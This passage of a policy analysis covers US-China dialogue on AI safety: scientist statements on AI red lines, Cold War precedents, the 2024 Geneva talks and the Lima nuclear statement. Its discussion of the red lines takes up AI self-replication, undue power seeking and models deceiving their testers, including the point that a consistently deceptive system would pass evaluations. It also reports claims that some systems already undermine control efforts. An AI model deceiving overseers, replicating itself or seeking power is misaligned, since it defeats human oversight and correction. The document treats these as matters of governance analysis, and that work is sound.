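At the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), scientists meet for a few days, debate a text, then sign and publish it. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams, by contrast, said nothing in public for more than a year. Four people convened the first IDAIS meeting in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing; Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu who is now at Tsinghua.

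FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, organised that meeting. The Safe AI Forum, which began as a FAR.AI project, has run the series since. Its leader, Fynn Heide, co-wrote the IAPS guide to such dialogues. The series fits the catastrophic-risk frame. According to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), the organisers wanted to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments and prevent the worst outcomes, including human extinction.

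### Oxford, and the sentence that came before it

In May 2023, CAIS published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio, his fellow Turing laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Ya-Qin Zhang also signed, as did Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The statement requires no action, which is surely one reason rival executives could all sign it. The Chinese signatures showed that the worry was not purely Western, but there were too few to show how common it was in China.

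The Oxford statement, issued five months later, made demands of governments and developers. Its 19 signatories wrote that AI may pose an existential risk within decades. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists them and includes the full text. They wanted governments to register every model above a certain level of ability, including open-source copies, monitor large data centres and require independent audits of developers. They also called for clear red lines but didn't specify them. If an AI system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. The signatories wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

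No head of a leading AI company signed this one. Max Tegmark of FLI and two researchers from GovAI signed it, but nobody from SCSP or CNAS did. Only four of the 19 signatories worked in China.

### The five red lines of Beijing

At the second meeting, in March 2024, participants set out the missing red lines. The Beijing Academy of AI, a state-backed laboratory, co-hosted it, and Hinton joined the signatories. More than half of the signatories were now based in China, including the chief executive of the AI developer Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind signed. By contrast, Western developers attended the Geneva company meetings, but the big Chinese developers did not.

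IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five red lines that AI must not cross and describes the list as incomplete. The wording of each line affects how a breach can be detected. The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid an ability, which testers can look for before a model's release. The line on power seeking forbids conduct, so someone has to monitor the system in use. The line on weapons concerns how much a system helps people design them.

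Under the replication heading, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or build a successor of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance. To check for copying, a tester can put a model in a sealed network with the tools it would need and see whether a second copy starts running. Improvement is much harder to define, because engineers already use AI to write code that goes into the next model. If an engineer approves every change without understanding it, the system has human approval, but the requirement restricts very little. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua made the same complaint about weapons whose human controllers merely accept the machine's recommendations.

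The rule that no AI system should take actions that "unduly" increase its power and influence is close to unusable as written. An AI agent that runs an online shop will acquire money, passwords and customers because its owner told it to. Without a list of what a system may acquire, and from whom, two honest inspectors could disagree about whether that agent had broken the rule.

Under the line on weapons, AI should not substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Researchers can measure part of this by giving one group of volunteers an AI model and another group only the internet, then comparing how far each gets with a related but harmless task. IDAIS's London statement of 2026 cites controlled studies of this kind, which found that AI gave substantial help in writing laboratory protocols for virology.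 Whether that crosses the line depends on what "substantially" means and on whether writing a protocol counts as designing a weapon.

The Beijing red line on cyberattacks is that no system should be able to autonomously carry out attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. This is probably the clearest of the five red lines, and the one AI has approached fastest. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) reports that the length of cyber task a leading model can complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months in early 2026. The London signatories wrote that some systems could already carry out offensive operations that once took specialists weeks, and could exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. On a plain reading, such systems have reached or crossed the Beijing line, though the London text never mentions red lines.

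The red line on deception differs from the other four because it concerns whether a system might cross them. No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would do so. A system that managed this would, by definition, pass its tests. Testers can set traps, for example by giving a model a reason to hide an ability they know it has, but these catch only systems that fail to deceive them. Such a system has arguably not deceived anyone consistently, so it may not have crossed the red line on deception.

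The signatories partly got around these problems by putting the burden of proof on developers, who should show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. A regulator would then not need to detect a breach as it happens. Countries would adopt matching rules, and an international audit would decide whether a country's rules were good enough for its AI to be sold abroad. Losing access to foreign markets, however, would not hurt a country that sold AI only at home. The signatories did not repeat the Oxford demand for immediate shutdown. They wanted international agreements with enforcement mechanisms, but they didn't describe the mechanisms. The lines themselves also remain hard to settle. Participants at a later meeting in Athens came up with seven areas for red lines, but The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) acknowledges that the specific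 lines do not represent full consensus.

### Venice and the "global public good"

The Venice meeting of September 2024 was about enforcement. The Berggruen Institute, which had also helped fund the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, co-hosted it. The signatories of its statement included former Irish president Mary Robinson, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, a researcher at Anthropic and the chief scientist of Zhipu.

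IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) takes the term "public good" from economics. A public good, such as clean air, is something that nobody can keep others from enjoying and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for the rest. People tend to underpay for such goods because they benefit whether they pay or not. If an AI system beyond anyone's control would harm every country, then precautions taken in Shanghai also protect people in Ohio, and neither government has enough reason to pay for all the precautions the world needs. This is the argument for funding them jointly.

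The Oxford statement had already used the phrase in English, but its Chinese version referred to a common interest of the whole world. The Chinese text of the Venice statement used the economists' term.

The claim that safety is a public good is right about the outcome, since nobody can be excluded from the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe. It's less convincing about the techniques for avoiding one. Many are dual use, so a competition-minded reader can accept the claim and still refuse to share the methods. The signatories wanted states to "carve out" safety as an area of cooperation, separate from the contest over capabilities. They conceded to the competition frame by assuming the contest would continue, but they didn't explain how to separate safety from capabilities.

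They proposed three things to build:

- An international body would bring together each country's AI safety authorities. It would see that members registered models, reported incidents, made contingency plans and set tripwires, meaning test results that trigger a response agreed in advance.
- Under a "safety assurance framework", a developer whose model passed an early-warning threshold would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors would check it, and monitoring would continue after release.
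- Global funds would pay for independent research on safety and on verification.

The third was the main departure from earlier statements, which had dealt with governments checking companies. The signatories now wanted methods by which governments could eventually check each other, including any declarations of large training runs. They mentioned audits, software logs and mechanisms built into AI chips. This addresses the concern of analysts who oppose an agreement because they expect Beijing to cheat, although so far it offers only a research programme, not inspections. The earlier demand for a third of research budgets became "a significant fraction". Futurism complained that the statement was relatively vague about what the risks are and how they might come about. That is a fair criticism of the Venice text alone, which mostly refers back to the Beijing list.

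### From Shanghai to London

The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai in July 2025, days before China's flagship AI conference. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that much of the resulting statement repeats earlier ones. But the earlier statements described mostly future dangers, whereas the signatories now declared that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts at control. They wanted developers to prove their systems safe, governments to agree on red lines that others can verify, and researchers to work on systems that are safe by design. The red lines would now cover behaviour, meaning actions that AI must never take. Red lines on behaviour are easier to agree on than red lines on ability, but the harm may be done by the time anyone observes the behaviour.

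IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists Dan Hendrycks of CAIS among the signatories, along with a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun and two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-backed think tank that tests AI and helps set standards. At the conference that followed, Eric Schmidt also proposed red lines for AI, an idea from the catastrophe-minded side, even though SCSP, the institution he founded, exists to outcompete China.

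A fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, shifted the series' focus to AI-enabled attacks. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the statement in English and Chinese. The signatories predicted that people outside government, from terrorist groups to lone individuals, would gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and that biological misuse would follow soon after. They called on the United States and China by name. They wanted thresholds of cyber ability that would trigger testing and delay a model's release, set in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They also called for compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They mentioned loss of control only towards the end, as a later danger for which the present threats should serve as a warning.

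The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began with weapons and moved towards loss of control, while IDAIS has moved in roughly the opposite direction. Terrorists with AI threaten both governments, which can address that threat without admitting that their own laboratories might lose control of an AI system. A competition-minded official could agree with most of the London text without changing their view of China.

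Anyone who wants to use these statements as agreed language should read both the English and Chinese versions, though. In English, the London signatories urge states to commit to prevention efforts, while the Chinese text has them commit to preventing the threats together. The stakes are trillions of dollars and millions of lives in the English text, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese. These differences are probably translation errors and do little harm in an open letter, but they strengthen the case for the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary.

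### The Cold War model

Scientists may be able to agree when their governments can't. Two physicists from rival countries can check the same calculation, and neither gives anything away by accepting the answer, whereas a diplomat who concedes a fact may weaken a negotiating position. The Beijing signatories also pointed to the Cold War, when, they wrote, coordination among scientists and governments "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe."

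The usual example is Pugwash, whose best-documented success concerns missile defence. According to von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics* (1989), American scientists told Soviet colleagues in 1964 that missile defences would fail against a determined enemy and provoke it into building more missiles, and proposed a treaty to limit them. The head of the Soviet delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical that January but more sympathetic by the end of the year, after further informal meetings. Some of the Soviet scientists had access to Soviet leaders, and in 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty.

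It is harder to say how much credit Pugwash deserves. *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* describes a literature review, commissioned by Open Philanthropy, that found relatively strong evidence that Pugwash played a key role in both the 1963 test ban and the 1972 treaty. The review itself, *Pugwash literature review* (Rubinson, 2019), warns that the conferences are hard to study because they are private. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet group, gave Pugwash more credit. A 1972 assessment from his papers, quoted in slides published by ICTP, a physics centre in Trieste, credits Pugwash proposals with six agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. He was writing about his own project for the leadership of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, so he had reason to overstate its influence. Soviet leaders might also have accepted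 limits on missile defence for other reasons, such as the cost.

Pugwash's failures are clearer than its successes. It probably had little influence on the limits the superpowers accepted on offensive missiles, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing into the 1980s. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb* points out that the 1996 comprehensive test ban is not in force. Scientists also could not always meet. Sachse recounts that in 1960 Cyrus Eaton, who funded the conferences, said the next session would be in Moscow because the State Department had refused to admit Chinese physicists.

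The ABM case is good evidence that scientists from a closed, one-party state can take an argument home and help change policy. It is weaker evidence for joint statements, because the persuasion in 1964 happened in repeated private conversations rather than through a public text. Joseph Rotblat, a founder of Pugwash, recalled in Peace Magazine's *The impact of Pugwash* that the early meetings were largely a process of education. It also took eight years to get from the argument to the treaty, which is very long by the standards of AI.

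*The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* (von Hippel, 2025) argues that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists if the public is engaged. If that's right, publicity may be more useful in a democracy, so a signed statement should do more good in Washington and the private meetings around it should do more in Beijing. The IDAIS organisers have tried both. After signing their statements in Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists presented them to senior Chinese officials and company executives.

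### Who used the statements

Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the four convenors, has made the strongest claim for the series. In the press release for the Venice meeting, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), he called the series' statements "a critical and credible source of references for many governments", "including China", but named no law or policy. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), also from the organisers, reports that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" for the red lines.

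There is some evidence outside the press releases that the five red lines reached government officials. In May 2024, two months after the Beijing meeting, Brian Tse of Concordia AI cited them to ministers at the AI summit in Seoul, according to a transcript that Concordia AI published. However, Tse later signed the Shanghai statement himself.

In 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing severe AI risks, written with Concordia AI, and evaluated 18 leading models against the framework's red lines and early-warning signs. These cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication, AI that does AI research without control, and deception. They recognisably include four of the five red lines in the Beijing statement, but have no separate entry for power seeking, the vaguest of the five. The joint statements may have influenced the framework,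 since researchers from the laboratory had signed the Venice statement. But the laboratory could also have borrowed from similar lists that Western developers had been writing for their own models.

Singapore has drawn on both the texts of these statements and the people behind them. The steering committee for the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an agenda for safety research, includes all four IDAIS convenors, along with Tegmark, Tse, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and a Singaporean official.

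None of this amounts to a government changing its policy because of a statement, and there is even less evidence of influence on the American side. Tsinghua University's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders chaired a public meeting on Capitol Hill in April 2026, where Tegmark and Xue warned about existential risk. Sanders is only one senator, and he does not set policy on China. Xiao's *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026) notes that the two governments held no formal talks on AI for two years after May 2024. The scientists signed the Venice, Shanghai and London statements during that gap, showing that they could agree while the governments were not talking, but their agreement was not enough to restart the talks.

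### Signatures and Party policy

Competition-minded institutions reply, correctly, that signatures bind no one and that Chinese scientists do not set Party policy. A stronger version of this argument holds that each joint statement could slow the United States a little without slowing China, because American scientists can lobby Congress and embarrass companies until they get a law, whereas the Party can ignore its scientists and still take credit for hosting them.

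The signatories want rules that apply in both countries and don't ask America to act first, which weakens the sharper version of the objection. They proposed the Venice verification plan because they expect governments to doubt each other. An American legislator could make a law conditional on Chinese reciprocity and stay within the spirit of the texts. Still, politics doesn't always follow the texts, and pressure from scientists works better in a country with elections and a free press.

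Soviet scientists didn't set Party policy either, but at least some of them seem to have helped change it. Party leaders do hear from Chinese scientists. Zheng Nanning, a senior computer scientist who did not sign any of the first four statements, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. In July he warned publicly that AI in charge of its own training might develop beyond human control. That month, Hinton and Yao met Shanghai's Party secretary, who is also a Politburo member, although the official account doesn't specify which risks they discussed.

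The critics have a stronger argument when they point out that the same few Chinese scientists keep signing these statements. Yao and Zeng, for instance, also signed NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, on AI and the life sciences. A dozen statements from one small circle should not be counted as a dozen separate pieces of evidence about Chinese opinion. Beijing clearly tolerates these signatures, and may do more than tolerate them, since two CAICT employees are on the Shanghai list. But tolerating them requires little of Beijing and makes China look responsible.

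The two sides may mean different things by safety. China Media Project, which studies Chinese political language, argues that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally. In July 2026 Xi Jinping raised the loss of control over AI for the first known time, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. But DigiChina doubts that China's leaders share the scientists' worry about systems whose goals differ from their makers', and it sees signs that the Party is leaning towards a broader idea of human control that includes preserving human judgement. Soviet leaders in the 1960s did not need to share an idea of safety with the Americans who argued against missile defence, because the argument concerned the Soviets' own missiles and money and held whether or not they trusted the Americans.

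## The official talks of 2023 and 2024

A government that invites Chinese officials to discuss AI has to defend the choice at home, as Britain did in the autumn of 2023 after inviting China to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, wrote to her successor, Rishi Sunak, asking him to withdraw the invitation. She argued that Beijing sees AI as a means of state control and a tool of national security, and that Britain should work with its allies instead. Sunak answered that any serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. His foreign secretary, James Cleverly, said that Britain could not protect its own public from the risks of AI if it shut out one of the countries building it.

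Truss worried about who would control the technology, while Cleverly worried about what it might do regardless of who controlled it. All three politicians were Conservatives, so party predicted politicians' views no better in London than in the US Senate.

China sent a vice-minister of science and technology to the Bletchley summit. It signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the United States and 26 other countries, according to the count in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a paper from an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The declaration warns that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether on purpose or by accident. It calls for a shared scientific understanding of the risks and for proportionate regulation, but it doesn't require any particular rule. On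 the second day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading developers on testing new models before release. Britain had included China in the talks but limited the testing agreement to friendly governments, which is roughly the division the competition frame would favor.

Some analysts took China's signature as evidence that the major powers' views on AI safety were converging. But in the same month China declined to sign an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 governments have endorsed. Camp and Bachman suspect that Beijing was willing to agree that AI in general was dangerous, but wanted to keep its military options open and so wouldn't sign a text that might restrict its own forces.

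### From Woodside to Geneva

Two weeks after Bletchley, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. According to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024), this was one of the summit's three main results, along with restored military contacts and a deal to curb exports of the chemicals used to make fentanyl. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later told the Los Angeles Times that Xi and his foreign minister seemed to believe in the idea. But Sullivan thought they felt much less urgency than the Americans did, and expected the process to play out over a long time (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026).

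US and Chinese officials held their governments' first talks devoted to AI on 14 May 2024, in a Geneva hotel. The Japan Times (2024) reported that about nine people from each side talked for seven hours.

Two men led the American delegation: Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. The White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department sent officials. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired for China. His delegation came from six bodies:

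- the Foreign Ministry
- the Ministry of Science and Technology
- the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy
- the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet and AI services
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
- the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office

Center's career is relevant to whether an institution's founding purpose predicts its people's views on China. He had led the writing of NSCAI's final report and then advised SCSP, according to Sunnylands' *Dr. Seth Center*, and these are the two institutions that fit the competition frame most clearly. NSCAI had left loss of control off its proposed agendas for talks with Beijing, but Center went to Geneva to discuss the risks of advanced AI. That February he had said that AI safety "truly needs to be a global conversation" and that it could include China despite the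 sanctions and political tension, according to Nextgov's *US has shared AI security interests with 'every country around the world'* (2024).

The Americans kept the official agenda narrow. A senior official told reporters beforehand that the talks would cover risk and safety, "with an emphasis on advanced systems", and would produce no deliverables. The official compared the talks to Cold War contacts with Moscow and said the delegation would also raise China's military use of AI. The official declined to comment on whether the two sides might pledge to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Dou (2024) reported in the Washington Post that the Americans wanted to learn how each side defined risk and safety. American officials also ruled out technical collaboration, according to *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*, a news summary by DeepLearning.AI.

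China wanted a broader conversation. According to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), Chinese representatives tried to get the United States to loosen its limits on technology sales and proposed joint research and development. The Americans had therefore excluded one of China's main proposals before the meeting began. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told the South China Morning Post (2024) that China also had reason to attend because it could gain insight and influence through international discussions and show itself to be a responsible power.

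### Two accounts of the same meeting

The two governments published separate accounts rather than a joint statement, and the differences between the accounts are the best public record of what each side wanted. The American version is the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). The Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America posted its version on WeChat, and the newsletter Geopolitechs published the original with a translation.

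| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| What they discussed | Each side's approach to AI safety and risk management | AI risks, global governance, and other issues of concern to each side |
| What AI should be | "Safe, secure, and trustworthy", so that rich and poor countries benefit | Centred on people, beneficial, safe and fair |
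| International rules | "Global consensus", with no mention of the United Nations | A global framework and standards, with the United Nations as the main channel |
| Complaint | "The misuse of AI, including by the PRC" | US restrictions on China and suppression of its AI |
| What comes next | Open lines of communication, as part of managing competition | Carrying out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

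Both accounts describe the conversation favorably and note that AI brings benefits and risks, but they share little else of substance. Neither mentions loss of control, nuclear weapons, or a date for another meeting.

The Chinese text refers to other issues "of concern to each side", which the newsletter mistranslates as issues of "mutual concern". The original wording is more accurate because the two governments' complaints were unrelated. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), which appeared in English on the Chinese government's website, avoids this mistake.

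Washington never explained what it meant by misuse. PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* noted that Watson gave no details. The earlier briefing to reporters points to military AI, while Geopolitechs guessed that she meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights. China's complaint was easier to interpret, because Beijing had long objected to the export controls that limit its access to advanced chips. The Commerce Department, which administers those controls, was at the talks, so Chinese officials could protest to it directly.

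The disagreement about the United Nations may be harder to resolve. China wants the UN to lead on AI partly to keep American companies and officials from writing the rules, and partly because this position appeals to developing countries. The United States has done much of its work on AI rules through the G7, a group of rich democracies that excludes China. Even if the two governments had agreed on every danger, they would still have had to decide where to write the rules.

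### What went wrong in the room

Neither Chhabra nor Center seems to have given a detailed public account of the meeting. The fullest account comes from four attendees who spoke to the Los Angeles Times two years later. They said the Americans arrived with high hopes, which ended abruptly when the Chinese officials dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls.

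Two months earlier, according to the organisers, Chinese officials had welcomed the red lines that scientists drew up in Beijing. If the four participants are right, the delegation in Geneva did not share that enthusiasm, or at least did not show it in what it said there. This is a reason to be cautious about claims that the scientists' statements had become a reference for the Chinese government.

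American officials disagree about whether the Chinese meant what they said. Sullivan thinks they did. He believes China's leaders expected AI to spread through factories and services, so American talk of loss of control seemed abstract to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China was uninterested in AGI or ignorant of its risks. He points out that Chinese engineers follow American AI closely, and that China is behind because it lacks computing power, not by choice.

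Experts in China had reasons to resist American advice on AI safety. Geopolitechs, whose author had attended several expert meetings that year, wrote that most Chinese experts cared more about China's right to develop AI than about safety, and that some thought China had already overtaken the United States on regulation. Chinese companies had to watermark AI output, check that their training data was legal and submit to safety evaluations. American developers had only made voluntary promises, and a new president could cancel Biden's executive order on AI, as Donald Trump did in 2025. These differences help explain why Chinese officials might have doubted that Washington would accept the restraint it was recommending.

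Later writers often blame the delegations. Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) says the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted to end export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) says much the same. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap* says generalists from the diplomatic service and the National Security Council staffed the American side, and that technical expertise was "sorely lacking in Geneva".

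The public lists name agencies rather than people, so they are inconclusive, but they cast doubt on the simple version of the mismatch. Center had worked as a government historian and Chhabra as a speechwriter, and neither attended as an engineer. Four of the six Chinese bodies deal with technology or industry, and one of them regulates AI products. The American delegation may well have included people who understood the models better. Still, the two sides' different purposes seem to matter more than their different training.

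China's choice of chair supports this reading. Geopolitechs pointed out that the Foreign Ministry's arms control department normally handles international negotiations on AI. Beijing instead gave the meeting to the department that manages relations with the United States, which suggests that it saw the talks mainly as part of that relationship. A diplomat responsible for the relationship would naturally raise the biggest grievance in it.

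MacCarthy and Schonander also write, probably wrongly, that the meeting focused on military uses of AI. The Americans described the subject as the risks of advanced systems, and China's military AI was one of their complaints. Neither side listed a defence ministry among its participants.

Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, blamed poor preparation. On the Brookings podcast he called the talks "shambolic" and said the two sides had arrived with different expectations of both the agenda and the result. They had spent months preparing, according to China-US Focus, but evidently hadn't agreed on what the meeting was for. Having engineers in the room would not have solved that problem, though it might have given the two sides something besides chips to discuss.

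### Why there was no second round

Neither account ruled out another meeting, and the Americans said they wanted one. In June 2024 Nathaniel Fick, the State Department's ambassador for digital policy, suggested that the governments could compare how they align advanced AI systems with human values. Sullivan discussed AI safety with Xi in Beijing at the end of August. But the officials who had met in Geneva never held a second full session.

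Trump's election is the usual explanation for why the talks stopped, but it explains only why they didn't continue in 2025. Sullivan says he told the incoming team that they should "really pick up that dialogue", but they took a much more hands-off view of AI and did not seem interested. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, had warned a week after Geneva that a Trump administration might suspend the talks. Biden remained in office for eight months after Geneva, but the Americans had little reason to repeat a meeting that had turned into an argument about chips, and the Chinese, who expected a long process, had little reason to hurry for a president about to leave.

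Asia Society argues that the channel ended mainly because it depended on political appointees and diplomats rather than on agencies with technical knowledge and authority over advanced models. The argument has some support, since the US AI Safety Institute, a technical body in the Commerce Department, survived the change of president under a new name. But a technical agency can only talk to China if the White House lets it, so an administration that saw no value in the dialogue could have stopped talks between engineers as easily as talks between diplomats. Technical staff would probably still have preserved the knowledge gained in Geneva, which would have made the talks easier to restart.

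The two governments continued to cooperate on United Nations resolutions that did not require anyone to give up chips or slow AI research. In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI, and in July the United States supported a Chinese one on helping developing countries use the technology. China's ambassador publicly thanked the Americans.

### The statement on nuclear weapons

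Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House reported that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official summary included the same point, whereas the two governments had published different accounts of the Geneva talks. The White House also reported that both leaders saw a need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Asia Society calls the principle of human control over nuclear weapons the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

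The Lima statement is narrower than many descriptions suggest. The Los Angeles Times wrote that the two sides had agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. That term covers the sensors that detect an attack, the software that interprets their signals and the networks that carry orders, as well as the final decision. Under the Lima wording, a country could use AI in all of these systems as long as a person decided whether to fire. A president with six minutes to respond to an AI system's warning would still meet that condition, even if the warning was false and there was no time to check it. The statement also places no limit on the weapons themselves. RSIS cites an estimate that China had about 500 warheads in January 2024, up from 410 a year earlier, against 3,708 in the American stockpile.

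The statement is not a treaty either. As MacCarthy and Schonander explain, neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. Each had its own reasons to keep humans in charge, and they negotiated only when and where to say so. The statement has no verification procedure, and it is hard to imagine either military accepting one, since the other country's inspectors would need to see how it decides to launch its missiles.

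The agreement succeeded in large part because it was so modest, and it also had nothing to do with chips. The United States gave up nothing new, because it had already made the same commitment in 2022 with Britain and France. American officials had publicly urged China and Russia to follow, and had hoped for early agreement on it in Geneva, according to Camp and Bachman. China probably gave up little too, because leaders who guard their authority so carefully are unlikely to want a machine to start a nuclear war on their behalf.

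There was also more preparation. Kimmel mentions a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024, and the Brookings–Tsinghua teams had already found that they shared the view. A single question that experts had discussed for years was much easier to settle than "AI risk and safety", particularly when two presidents wanted a result from their final meeting.

How much the Geneva talks in May contributed to the November statement is uncertain. AI Safety in China writes that the talks "produced" it. They may have helped by leading officials to deal with each other on the subject, but the idea was older than the talks, and neither government's account of Geneva mentions it. Sullivan called the statement "a breaking of the seal that we could actually do something on AI", which describes its diplomatic value well. The statement does very little to protect against loss of control, because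 it covers only one decision about one type of weapon.

### Two lessons from the same talks

For the people who worry most about China, the Geneva talks confirmed a suspicion, because the United States had offered to discuss a danger to everyone and China had used the occasion to attack export controls. Sullivan, whose administration had proposed the talks, said the Chinese "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Some Americans also fear a trap. The Los Angeles Times describes a familiar pattern in which Beijing says it is behind, asks for allowances and gets them. Its examples are China's entry into the World Trade Organization and its cybersecurity talks with the Obama administration, both of which Washington came to regret.

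Chhabra's later views show how little room there was for a bargain. He went on to lead national security policy at Anthropic, whose founders worried about AI safety. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, a September 2025 interview, he argued that chips are America's main advantage for the next several years and that the Chinese military will use whatever AI Chinese companies build. Someone who believes this can't trade chips for safety promises, because the chips would let China catch up. Singer, who is much more hopeful about talks, also opposes such a trade and says the Americans rejected it in 2024.

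Some people who distrust China still support talks. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. She wants to keep talking because it shows Americans where Chinese AI is succeeding and failing, and because a country that cuts itself off can't understand its rival's weaknesses, "much less how to exploit" them. Her argument for engagement is based entirely on competition, which also gives Chinese officials a strong reason to say as little as possible. Tong Zhao thinks Beijing also came to Geneva partly for insight, so both governments may have sent people to learn about the other side.

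People who worry most about catastrophe concluded that the channel had needed more time and better preparation. One seven-hour meeting is too little evidence that Chinese officials will never discuss extreme risks. Singer thinks the conversation that failed in 2024 has since become possible, because China has invested more in AI safety. He cites the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for extreme risks, and an Anthropic co-founder found their results similar to his own company's. Singer would start talks with how to test models, and would forbid either side to share the prompts it uses to extract sensitive data or specialised knowledge of biology.

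Asia Society is less sure that finding the right experts would be enough. It describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know how to test a model usually have no authority over decisions, which are made by people who don't know how. A delegation of scientists might have had a much better conversation in Geneva, but their ministries might still have ignored it.

The two camps differ less in their practical advice than in their accounts of the Geneva talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who wants tighter export controls, would limit talks to AI safety and keep chips off the agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander agree, but they disagree with him about what the talks should produce. McGuire would seek agreements that constrain Chinese AI and, to a lesser degree, American AI. MacCarthy and Schonander would have technical staff exchange methods regularly without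 negotiating anything, at least until there is more trust.

Whether their shared advice would work depends on why China brought up export controls. If China came to Geneva only to get the controls weakened, it would have no reason to attend talks that left them out. The Lima statement is some evidence against that view, since Beijing agreed to it without any public US concession on chips. But China gave up almost nothing by agreeing, so the statement doesn't show whether Beijing would accept a limit that required it to give up more.

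## Sharing safety techniques with a rival

Sharing a safety technique is a bigger concession than the Lima statement was, because it gives the rival knowledge that a government cannot take back. The United States had to decide whether to share such techniques during the Cold War, and people who want it to work with China on AI safety often cite what it did.

### Permissive action links

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon that stops anyone from setting it off without authorisation. The Americans developed PALs largely because they worried about the weapons they kept with their allies. Around 1960, inspectors in West Germany and Turkey found planes carrying live American bombs, with local pilots in the cockpit and one young American sentry on guard. The Executive Office of the President's *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160*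 (1962) outlines the response, a crash programme under President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to fit the locks to American weapons in Europe.

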